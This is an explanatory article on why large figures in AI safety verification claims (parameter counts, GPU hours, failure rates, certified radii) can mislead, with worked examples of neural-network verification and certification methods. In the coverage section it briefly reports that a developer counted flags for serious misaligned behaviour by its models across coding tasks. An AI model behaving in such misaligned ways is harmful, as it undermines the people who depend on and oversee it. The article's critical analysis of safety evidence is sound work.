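# Why Large Verification Numbers Can Mislead in AI Safety Claims

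## What a verification claim contains and which numbers are advertised

A verification claim is a statement that a named system has a stated property on a stated set of inputs, together with the method that shows it. Engineers make such claims about aircraft software and computer chips. In AI safety, researchers and companies make them about neural networks, for example that an image classifier keeps its answer when someone alters a few pixels, or that a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters or weights, are set by training on data. Reading the parameters does not reveal how the network will behave on an input that was not in its training data, so people who depend on the network need other evidence.

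The public usually gets that evidence as a number, such as a count of parameters, hours of simulated attack or failures per 100,000 conversations. The strength of the claim depends on details that the number leaves out, so a big number can make a weak claim look strong.

### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim has five parts.

1. The exact system, with its version. A model on its own and the same model behind a content filter are two systems. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model family, the scores for disallowed content belong to the bare model, without the outer safeguards of the product.
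2. The property, meaning the precise condition that someone proved or tested.
3. The input set, meaning the inputs for which the property is supposed to hold.
4. The method: a proof, a statistical estimate or a test.
5. The assumptions, meaning whatever the method takes for granted. Proofs about neural networks commonly assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) accordingly separates the theoretical network that a proof describes from the network that someone deploys.

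Filling in all five can change how a headline reads. In 2025, Lagrange Labs, a company that builds cryptographic proofs of AI computations, announced the "world's first cryptographic proof" of inference (running a trained model to get an output) by Google's language model Gemma3. According to the company's documentation, proofs of this type establish that the expected model ran and that the results follow correctly from it. The property verified is faithful computation, so a harmful answer passes if it was computed correctly.

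A competitor, Attestable, announced similar proofs in August 2026 for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists the limits the company gave in its technical post. The prover handled up to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context, while the model accepts 256,000, and it rounded the numbers in all matrix multiplications to integers. The post did not name the proof system, so outsiders could not check its security. The 31 billion figure describes only the first of the five parts, and only partially, because the rounding makes a slightly different system.

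### A small example

The usual teaching example is a classifier for handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose the network takes the 784 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, passes them through one layer of 100 units and outputs ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. This tiny network has 79,510 parameters. Suppose also that it correctly labels one image, x₀, as a 7.

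Most formal claims about networks fit one pattern, which Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write in roughly this form:

> for every x in X, the output f(x) is not in the unsafe set S.

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs, and S is the set of outputs that must never occur. For the digit, let X be every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than 0.02, and let S be every list of scores in which some other digit ties with or beats the 7. The statement then means that no change of at most 0.02 per pixel alters the answer. Researchers call this property local robustness, meaning that the model's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one chosen input. It is local because it concerns only x₀ and the images near it, so another image of a 7 needs its own proof.

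The norm is the rule for measuring distance. The L-infinity norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, so every image in X lies within 0.02 of x₀. The L2 norm squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. If all 784 pixels change by 0.02, the L2 distance is 0.56. An image in which only one pixel changes, by 0.56, is also 0.56 away in L2, but it lies far outside X. An L2 radius of 0.56 and an L-infinity radius of 0.02 describe regions of different shape, so the two numbers can't be compared directly as measures of how large each guarantee is.

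Even with only the 256 levels of grey that ordinary image files store, X contains more than 10⁶⁰⁰ images, too many for any program to try one at a time. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for every input in the set, or to find an input that breaks it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion.

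Many verifiers avoid trying each input by passing whole ranges of values through the network and computing limits that the output cannot exceed. These limits can be looser than necessary, as a two-variable example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. The simplest range method misses this cancellation because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. Each can reach 2, so the method computes an upper limit of 4 for z.

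Now suppose the property is "z never exceeds 3". The property is true, but the limit of 4 is too loose to prove it, so the method returns no conclusion. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. This one is sound but not complete. Verifiers are usually made complete by splitting the input set into pieces and computing the limits again for each piece. Here one split is enough. With x₂ between −1 and 0, or between 0 and 1, the same crude method gives a limit of 3 in both halves, which proves the property.

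On real networks the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and deciding such properties exactly is NP-complete for common network types, so no known method is fast in every case. Ladner and Althoff note that the best verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but not complete. Researchers also include a time limit in the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), defines each contest problem as a network, a property specification and a timeout. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the specification as a condition on the inputs paired with a condition on the outputs, so it covers two of the five parts.

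### Proof, statistical guarantee and test

If the assumptions hold and the verifier is sound, a proof covers every input in the set, including ones nobody has thought of, but it gives no information about an input just outside the set.

A statistical guarantee has a stated chance of being wrong. The best-known example for classifiers is randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The *Robustness Testing Guide* presents it as an alternative to deterministic verification that scales to large networks. Because a program can't check every possible noisy copy, it uses a random sample, and the stated chance of error accounts for the possibility that the sample is unrepresentative. If the allowed error is 0.1% per image, up to ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images would be unsurprising. Other statistical claims concern an average, such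 as a chatbot breaking a rule in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. Such a claim can be true even if one particular prompt makes the chatbot fail every time.

Of these methods, testing on samples gives the weakest support for a claim but the strongest refutation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a test checks one specific input, not the whole set. A million passed tests on the digit classifier would leave almost all of the 10⁶⁰⁰ images untested, while one failure would disprove the claim.

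Tests and proofs can also bound the same quantity from opposite sides. Ladner and Althoff studied the simplified stand-in networks that researchers use to describe a language model's computation as a list of human-readable features. They measured how much of that list survives a slight rewording of the input. Each successful attack puts a ceiling on the worst-case overlap between the original and new lists, and a proof puts a floor under it. For one layer of the small language model GPT-2, even after retraining the stand-in, they could prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive. A report that gave only the ceiling would make the list look more stable than anyone has shown it to be.

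The same paper illustrates a general problem with scores using a stand-in that has the same harmless features switched on for every input. Its overlap score is provably a perfect 1, yet it gives no information about the model. The two researchers therefore first require a bound on how far the stand-in's output can differ from the model's. Their example suggests asking whether any advertised figure could rise while the property, the input set and the evidence stayed the same or got weaker.

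### Five kinds of advertised number

Most published figures measure the size of the system, the strength of the guarantee, the effort spent, the coverage of the tests or the observed failure rate.

Research papers give a network's size as a parameter count, and verified networks include ones with 138 million and over a billion parameters. For ordinary software, the number may be a count of programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude "formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries". Smith (2026) used a larger number in the headline for the same work, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. The count of 123 would rise to 200 if someone added 77 easy libraries, or proved something weaker about each library. To judge the claim, a reader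 needs to know which security properties were proved and under what assumptions about the machine.

Claims about strength often take the form of a percentage or a radius. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises a tool that checks chatbot answers by formal logic and "delivers up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". In the same sentence, AWS offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". A proof has no accuracy rate, so the 99% must come from some set of examples, which the announcement does not name. If the figure is the share of correct answers that the tool recognises, a tool that approved every answer would score 100%.

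Effort is the amount of work that went into the verification. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that it had dedicated "over 700,000 A100e GPU hours" to an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request. If the unit means hours on the equivalent of one Nvidia A100 chip, that is about 80 years on a single chip. A search on that scale will probably find things that a short one misses, but a clumsier search that ran twice as long would double the figure. The hours are evidence about the model only when reported with a description of the attacks and a count of what they found.

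For coverage, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, cites "a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks" (Codex is the company's coding agent). Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. This comparison is informative because both models faced the simulation, but the number of tasks is less informative by itself. Strictly, coverage is the share of some list, such as hazard categories, that has been tested, and a task count doesn't measure that share. Ten thousand more tasks of a familiar sort would raise the count but might not test any new hazard.

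A failure rate can fall, even to zero, without any gain in safety. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break the company's harassment policy in "approximately 8.6 out of every 100,000" turns of real conversation. To make the forecast, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used an automatic grader to label the results. The sample left out users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and conversations that included images or other media. A grader that missed more violations would produce a lower rate from the same replies, and an easier set of conversations would also lower the rate. OpenAI also reports scores on a deliberately difficult set and warns that the error rates there do not represent average traffic, so the same model can have very different failure rates that are both accurately reported.

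### The case for publishing them

These numbers are still useful. A full statement of property, input set and assumptions can run to many pages, while a parameter count or a failure rate fits on one line and is easy to update with each release. Short figures can also be compared if somebody holds the rest of the claim fixed, as the verification competition does with some rigour. Ladner and colleagues describe common file formats for networks and properties, machines of equal cost, and a scoring rule that gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool cannot improve its ranking by guessing. Under those conditions, a higher score means a better tool on those problems.

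Verifying a larger network, too, often means that someone has removed a real obstacle. The memory of a graphics chip limits many verifiers. In one example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single wide layer fill about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any of its own calculations. Verifying a bigger network than anyone managed last year probably took some new engineering, even if the property is no more useful than before.

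Developers' own test scores can show progress in the same way. Prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads through its tools. On a set of these, OpenAI reports that the score for search and function calls rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large gain against known attacks. However, in its section on disallowed content, the company cautions that scores from outside the current table are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

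## Parameter counts of verified networks

Pushing ranges of values through a network, as in the digit example, takes only a little more computation than running the network once, so millions of extra parameters are no great obstacle in themselves if they fit in memory. The hard part is getting limits tight enough to prove something, and the parameter count is a poor guide to how hard that is.

### Bounds first, then cases

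Most networks apply a nonlinear step after each layer. The most common one is ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into zero. Here is a network with two inputs, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
> h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
> y = h₁ + h₂

The range method from the earlier example, known as interval bound propagation, calculates that both sums inside the brackets lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. But y never reaches 4, because h₁ is 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ is 2 only when x₂ is −1.

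A tighter method, CROWN, keeps formulas in the original inputs instead of bare ranges. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that it replaces the bent graph of ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(t) never rises above the line (t + 2)/2. Putting that line in place of both ReLUs gives

> y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the limit drops from 4 to 3. The remaining slack comes from the straight line, which lies well above ReLU near the bend at zero.

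To get rid of that slack, the verifier splits the problem into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, and if it is negative, h₁ is exactly zero. Two neurons make four cases, and in each of them y is a plain linear formula:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y equals | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or zero | positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive or zero | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
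| negative | positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

So the maximum of y is 2, reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. When x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the interval limit on h₂ already gives 2, so only the other half needs a second split. Researchers call this alternation branch and bound. The tool α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place at VNN-COMP 2026, combines it with CROWN-style bounds and processes large batches of cases at once on a graphics chip.

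A verifier can also slice the inputs, as in the earlier two-variable example. Cutting the range of x₂ into strips of width w lowers the interval limit to 2 + w, so twenty strips are enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.1. Slicing works well for networks with few inputs, but a standard 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528, which is far too many.

### A million idle neurons

The example network has six weights. Someone could add a million neurons to the hidden layer, each with two incoming weights of any value and an outgoing weight of zero. This would raise the parameter count to 3,000,006 without changing any output, because the network would multiply each new neuron's value by zero before it reached y.

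The proof stays the same too. CROWN works backwards from y, so the new neurons have a coefficient of zero in its formulas and don't affect the result. Many of them may be positive for some inputs and negative for others, but splitting on them would not change any limit. The network is now half a million times larger, but the guarantee is still only that y never exceeds 2.

Inspecting the weights would easily expose this kind of padding. Large counts can also arise without any intent to mislead. Vorobyov and Ilyushin built a network with over a billion weights in its one hidden layer, ran CROWN on it and measured the memory used. Splitting the work between two graphics cards cut the peak on each card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. This is a useful engineering result, but they reported only memory use, and a headline about "verifying a billion-parameter network" would also need a property that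 was checked and a verdict on whether it holds.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The difficulty of verifying a network depends heavily on the size of the input set, even when the weights stay the same. In the example, let x₁ range only from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ only from −0.25 to 0.25. Both sums then lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both ReLUs stay active and the network reduces to y = 2x₁. CROWN finds the exact maximum on this smaller set without any splits.

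A neuron is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative somewhere in the input set. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about a million for n = 20. A network with a hundred million parameters and a few undecided neurons can therefore be easier to verify than one with 300 neurons that are nearly all undecided. The number of undecided neurons is a much better measure of difficulty than the parameter count, although that number also depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are.

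Memory use follows the same pattern once splitting begins. For a small digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights took 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes of the straight lines, which the verifier stores for each neuron in each open case, took about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two cards saved no memory for this network.

Depth makes the problem worse because looseness compounds from layer to layer. In one experiment, the two researchers replaced CROWN's bounds with interval bounds in some of the inner layers. On a network with four layers of 256 neurons, this moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 from the reference values. With six such layers, it moved them by 750 to 790. Both sets of bounds were still sound, but a bound that is hundreds of units too loose will hardly ever show that one score stays above another.

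Architecture also matters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply pairs of numbers that both vary with the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly.

Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of their stand-in networks for GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of errors that a verifier computes, and the proven limit on its error fell by about 90%. The retraining changed the values of the weights without changing the number of parameters.

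### 138 million parameters against 13,300

Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 show that a much larger network can be checked for narrower properties. VGGNET16 uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its smallest properties cover changes to only one pixel of a given image. ACAS Xu uses networks with 300 hidden neurons and about 13,300 parameters each, and its properties cover whole regions of aircraft states.

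The single-pixel properties are feasible to verify partly because changing one pixel affects few neurons in the first layer. Each neuron in the first layer of VGG16 takes in a patch of three by three pixels, so one changed pixel affects at most nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 neurons out of 3.2 million. The verifier can treat the rest as constants. The affected area widens in later layers, but those have far fewer neurons. Also, about 103 million of the 138 million parameters are in one layer near the end, where the verifier's extra work is mostly one large matrix multiplication.

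The ACAS Xu networks come from research on collision avoidance for aircraft. Each takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", with lower scores being better. One well-known property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The region this property covers is not centred on a recorded flight, and the proof includes situations that nobody has simulated. Many of the 300 neurons can be undecided over such a wide region, so verification requires substantial splitting. Because the networks have only five inputs, dividing the region into smaller pieces is practical.

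The smaller network's guarantee is more informative for an engineer who wants to know whether a system behaves properly in use. The competition's scoring gives no extra credit for size. Ladner and colleagues scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool earns 100 points, whether the network has 13,300 parameters or 138 million. They cap the total time at six hours per benchmark, so a missing result may only mean that time ran out.

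Benchmark networks tend to be small when their architecture is difficult to verify. A vision transformer is a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches, and a common standard version has about 86 million parameters. The one from VNN-COMP that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested has two blocks and about 75,000 parameters. For YOLO, a family of object detectors, the competition uses only a backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. The parameter counts therefore partly reflect how much the people who proposed the benchmarks had cut from the networks beforehand.

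### LipNeXt and networks built for certification

In January 2026, a group at Carnegie Mellon University reported certified image classifiers with one and two billion parameters (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, *LipNeXt*, 2026). The group did not use CROWN or split any cases, because the design of the network makes both unnecessary.

The method rests on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can stretch distances. If moving the input by a distance d never moves the list of output scores by more than L times d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, give the resulting certificate. For the L2 norm it is

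> certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The gap between the two scores is called the margin. The factor √2 appears because the worst change both lowers the top score and raises the runner-up. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, each of the two can move by d/√2, which reduces the margin by √2 · d. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L equal to 1, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. Running the network once gives both scores, so computing the certificate takes one more subtraction and one more division.

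Nearly all of the work goes into knowing L and keeping it small. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives an upper bound on L, but for an ordinary network this bound is far too large. If each of 32 layers can double a distance, the bound is about four billion, and the resulting radius is too small to be useful. LipNeXt avoids this by using only layers with a constant of 1, so the product is 1 at any depth.

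LipNeXt's main layers multiply lists of numbers by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the lists without changing the distances between them. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, the network shifts some of the numbers by one position, which also preserves distances. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so there is little alternative to the shift LipNeXt uses. For the nonlinear step, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some of the numbers, which can bring two points closer together but never push them apart.

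An ordinary training step would make the matrices no longer orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues instead update each matrix by multiplying it by an approximate rotation, and reset it to the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data. With this scheme, the bigger network needs more computation to train and run but is no harder to certify.

The table shows their results on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, next to those of two earlier designs with the same kind of certificate. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. Both radii are L2 distances and are small for an image of this size.

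| Model | Parameters | Clean / certified, radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with extra synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

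Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and the certificates at radius 1.

At the smaller radius, a LipNeXt model 23 times the size of BRONet had certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than the BRONet trained on the same kind of data. It was only half a point higher than the BRONet trained with synthetic images, which LipNeXt did not use here. At radius 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats LiResNet by about eight points of certified accuracy, but the larger gain is in clean accuracy, which more than doubled. LiResNet's predictions are certified at this radius for about three quarters of the images it classifies correctly, compared with just over half for the largest LipNeXt. That model still has no certified correct prediction for more than three quarters of the test images.

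On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network from roughly 64 million parameters to a billion. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%, with each doubling of the parameter count adding 1.6 to 2.0 points. That is a real achievement in a field where gains had tended to level off early. But the benefit depended on where the parameters were added. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width left certified accuracy at about 27%. Among networks with a billion parameters, certified accuracy ranged from 28.6% to 30.0% depending on their shape.

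On smaller datasets, a larger network could have lower certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius tested from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small training set. LipNeXt was also not the first certified model with more than a billion parameters. A 2023 model had 1.1 billion, but in Hu and colleagues' comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 23.2%, compared with 32.0% for a LipNeXt with 64 million.

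A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correctly classified images, but a statement that a billion-parameter network "has certificates" doesn't show whether the certified answers are correct.

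### What researchers have proved about language models

LipNeXt leaves out attention, the operation that sets how much weight each token in a transformer gives to the others, because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound. Language models depend on attention, so researchers who want proofs about them have to bound it directly. The models they study are small by current standards. The most common is GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters in its smallest version.

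*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2's attention heads, which each compute one set of attention weights. The main property it examines is that the token with the highest weight stays the same when the input changes slightly. The changes are made to the embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers that represent each token inside the model, and every number may change by up to a limit ε.

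With ε at 0.001, the new method certified this property for 70.2% of cases in the first layer and 47.9% in the second. The strongest attacks in the paper failed to change the top token in 72.7% and 78.1% of cases, respectively, which leaves about 30% of second-layer cases unresolved. An ordinary CROWN verifier certified 0.2% in that layer. The new method does better because it keeps the products inside attention as exact polynomials and uses the constraint that attention weights sum to 1.

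The input sets are tiny. By the paper's calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Replacing one word would take the input well outside the set, so the original sentence is the only one the proof covers. The other points in the set are embeddings that correspond to no text. The reported dimensions also imply inputs of only eight tokens.

Within those limits, the proofs can be informative. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer as doing the same job, attending to a repeated word. With ε at 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. The results still depend mostly on the size of the input set. When ε rose from 0.001 to 0.002, the certified rate of the more stable head fell from 95% to zero.

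The same paper also tests whether the most likely next token stays the most likely for the whole of GPT-2. With ε at 0.002, the method certified this for 45 of 50 inputs when comparing against only the 20 leading candidates, and for 20 of 50 when comparing against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Both 90% and 40% are correct figures for the same 124-million-parameter language model, and they differ only in the property being verified.

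These end-to-end results also fall short of a full proof. The method approximates the network with a linear formula and must bound the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues derive a guaranteed bound but find it too loose, so they estimate the error from samples and double it. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, but the doubled estimate could still be too low. The results for the first layer do not need this step.

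They also tried the next size up, GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. With ε halved to 0.0005, they certified 41.1% of cases in its second layer, while attacks showed that at most 90.9% could be certified. Each example took about 45 minutes. The larger model was tested on a smaller input set than the previous one, and the gap between the certified share and the upper limit was wider.

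Ladner and Althoff bounded the error of their stand-in networks one GPT-2 layer at a time. Linking these results into a guarantee for the whole model would require the set of values leaving one layer to fit inside the set verified for the next. They write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they built each layer's set from sampled sentences instead of carrying one set through from the input. For the layer they examined most closely, the set was about five times too small to meet this condition. Proofs can therefore cover every layer of a 124-million-parameter model without proving anything about the model as a whole.

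Vorobyov and Ilyushin's work on multiple graphics cards includes one transformer, the 75,000-parameter vision model. They showed that two cards gave exactly the same bounds as one after ten rounds of splitting. This confirms that the software works on attention layers, but the model is still far from a language model. None of these properties concerns what a chatbot writes in a whole answer, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request.

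### Safe Intelligence and 300 million parameters

Safe Intelligence, which grew out of Imperial College London, offers software for validating AI models. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, says the platform uses verification techniques to check models under a broader set of conditions than standard testing can. In 2025, the company reported that it had validated image classifiers with up to 300 million tunable parameters, including vision transformers, according to a profile published by the conference series AI Engineer. According to the same profile, the method is provably sound only under specified conditions.

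The method, H²V, verifies local robustness to geometric changes, which means the classifier should keep its answer when someone rotates, scales or shifts a given image. These changes have four dimensions in total, one for the angle, one for the scale and two for the shift, and that number does not grow with the network or the image. When every pixel may change independently, the input set has as many dimensions as the image has values. This difference explains much of the gap between 300 million parameters and the 75,000 of the competition's vision transformer.

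*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents a method called H²V. The method first draws a single curve through the space of possible changes to the input, which turns a search over several numbers into a search over one. It then estimates how fast the classifier's margin can change along the curve and uses that estimate to compute a lower limit on the margin. If the limit is above zero, no change in that space alters the classifier's answer.

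In a simplified example with rotation alone, suppose someone runs the classifier at every second degree and finds a margin of at least 0.6 each time. Every angle in between is within one degree of a tested one. If the margin changes by at most 0.5 per degree, it never falls below 0.1, and the classifier is robust to all the rotations in the range. That conclusion may be false if the true rate is 1 per degree, because the margin could then drop to −0.4 between two tested angles.

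H²V refines its estimate of the rate as it goes. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that the search might settle on a wrong answer, but they identify conditions under which it provably does not. Outside those conditions they rely on heuristics, and they found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmark problems, including some from VNN-COMP. They ran ImageNet experiments on networks from ResNet34 to ResNet152 and on vision transformers. ResNet152 has about 60 million parameters, so the figure of 300 million probably belongs to a vision transformer. A result for that model is a proof if its run met the soundness conditions, and strong experimental evidence otherwise. Either way, it applies to one image and a stated range of rotations, scalings and shifts.

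## What a certified radius covers

The LipNeXt certificates guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same for any image within a distance of 36/255 or 1 of a photograph. Which altered photographs this includes also depends on the norm, the scale of the pixel values and the number of values in the image. Two radii are comparable only if all three match.

### Converting between norms

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each value lies between 0 and 1 and takes one of the usual 256 levels, adjacent levels differ by 1/255.

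Changing every value by the same amount c gives an L2 distance of c times the square root of 150,528, which is about 388c. An L2 radius of 1 therefore allows an even change of 1/388 per value, or 0.66 of one level. Because files hold only whole levels, an attacker could instead change about 65,000 of the values by one level each. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives more concentrated changes within the same radius: 255 levels on one value, 80 on each of ten, 25 on each of 100, or 8 on each of 1,000. The smaller LipNeXt radius of 36/255 allows a change of one level on each of 1,296 values, which is less than 1% of the values in an image this size.

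An L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels at once. The largest such change has an L2 length of 388 × 8/255, or about 12.2, so a proof at L2 radius 1 does not cover it. A proof at L-infinity radius 8/255 does not cover every change within L2 radius 1 either. For example, changing a single value by 100 levels has an L2 length of only 0.39 but exceeds the L-infinity limit.

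The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes without squaring them. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports 39% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L1 radius of 4. Cohen and colleagues report 12% at an L2 radius of 3. The first result has both the larger radius and the larger percentage, but its guarantee covers fewer altered versions of each image. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, any image within an L1 distance of 4 from the original is also within an L2 distance of 2, well inside the L2 radius of 3.

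| Certificate for a 224 × 224 colour image | Largest change to a single value | Even change to all values |
|---|---|---|
| L1 radius 4 | 255 levels, in up to four values | 0.007 of a level |
| L2 radius 1 | 255 levels, in one value | 0.66 of a level |
| L-infinity radius 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |

A claim should also specify which input values may change. The VGGNET16 benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe includes some properties that let a single pixel vary and others that let all 150,528 input values vary.

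### Scale and image size

Many classifiers first normalise their inputs by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. For ImageNet photographs the standard deviation is about 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1, so normalising stretches all distances by a factor of about 4.4. A radius of 1 on the original scale becomes about 4.4 after normalising, or 255 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the set of protected images is the same in all three cases.

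The verification competition uses both pixel scales, 0 to 255 and 0 to 1. Ladner and colleagues list L-infinity radii from 1 to 15 for a traffic-sign benchmark and 1/255 for a vision-transformer benchmark. The traffic-sign radii must be on the 0 to 255 scale, because a radius of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale would include every possible image. The smallest traffic-sign radius therefore allows the same one-level change to each pixel value as the vision-transformer radius.

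Image size matters most for L2 radii. When the change is spread evenly, an L2 radius of 1 allows each value to change by about 9 levels on an MNIST digit with 784 values, 4.6 levels on a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, and 0.66 of a level on the 224 by 224 photograph.

### How randomized smoothing produces a radius

Unlike LipNeXt's method, randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. The most widely used smoothing procedure is that of Cohen and colleagues, according to *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

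Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary trained model, called the base classifier. A second model, the smoothed classifier, runs the base classifier on noisy copies of an image and returns the majority answer. The noise added to each value in the image is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. When r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so p can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, which is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. For that classifier the probability falls to

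> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The winning answer keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which gives

> certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

If p is 0.84, the radius is about σ. If p is 0.99, it is about 2.3σ.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
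2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the radius that it gives. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on p is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.29, and the certified radius is about 1.1.

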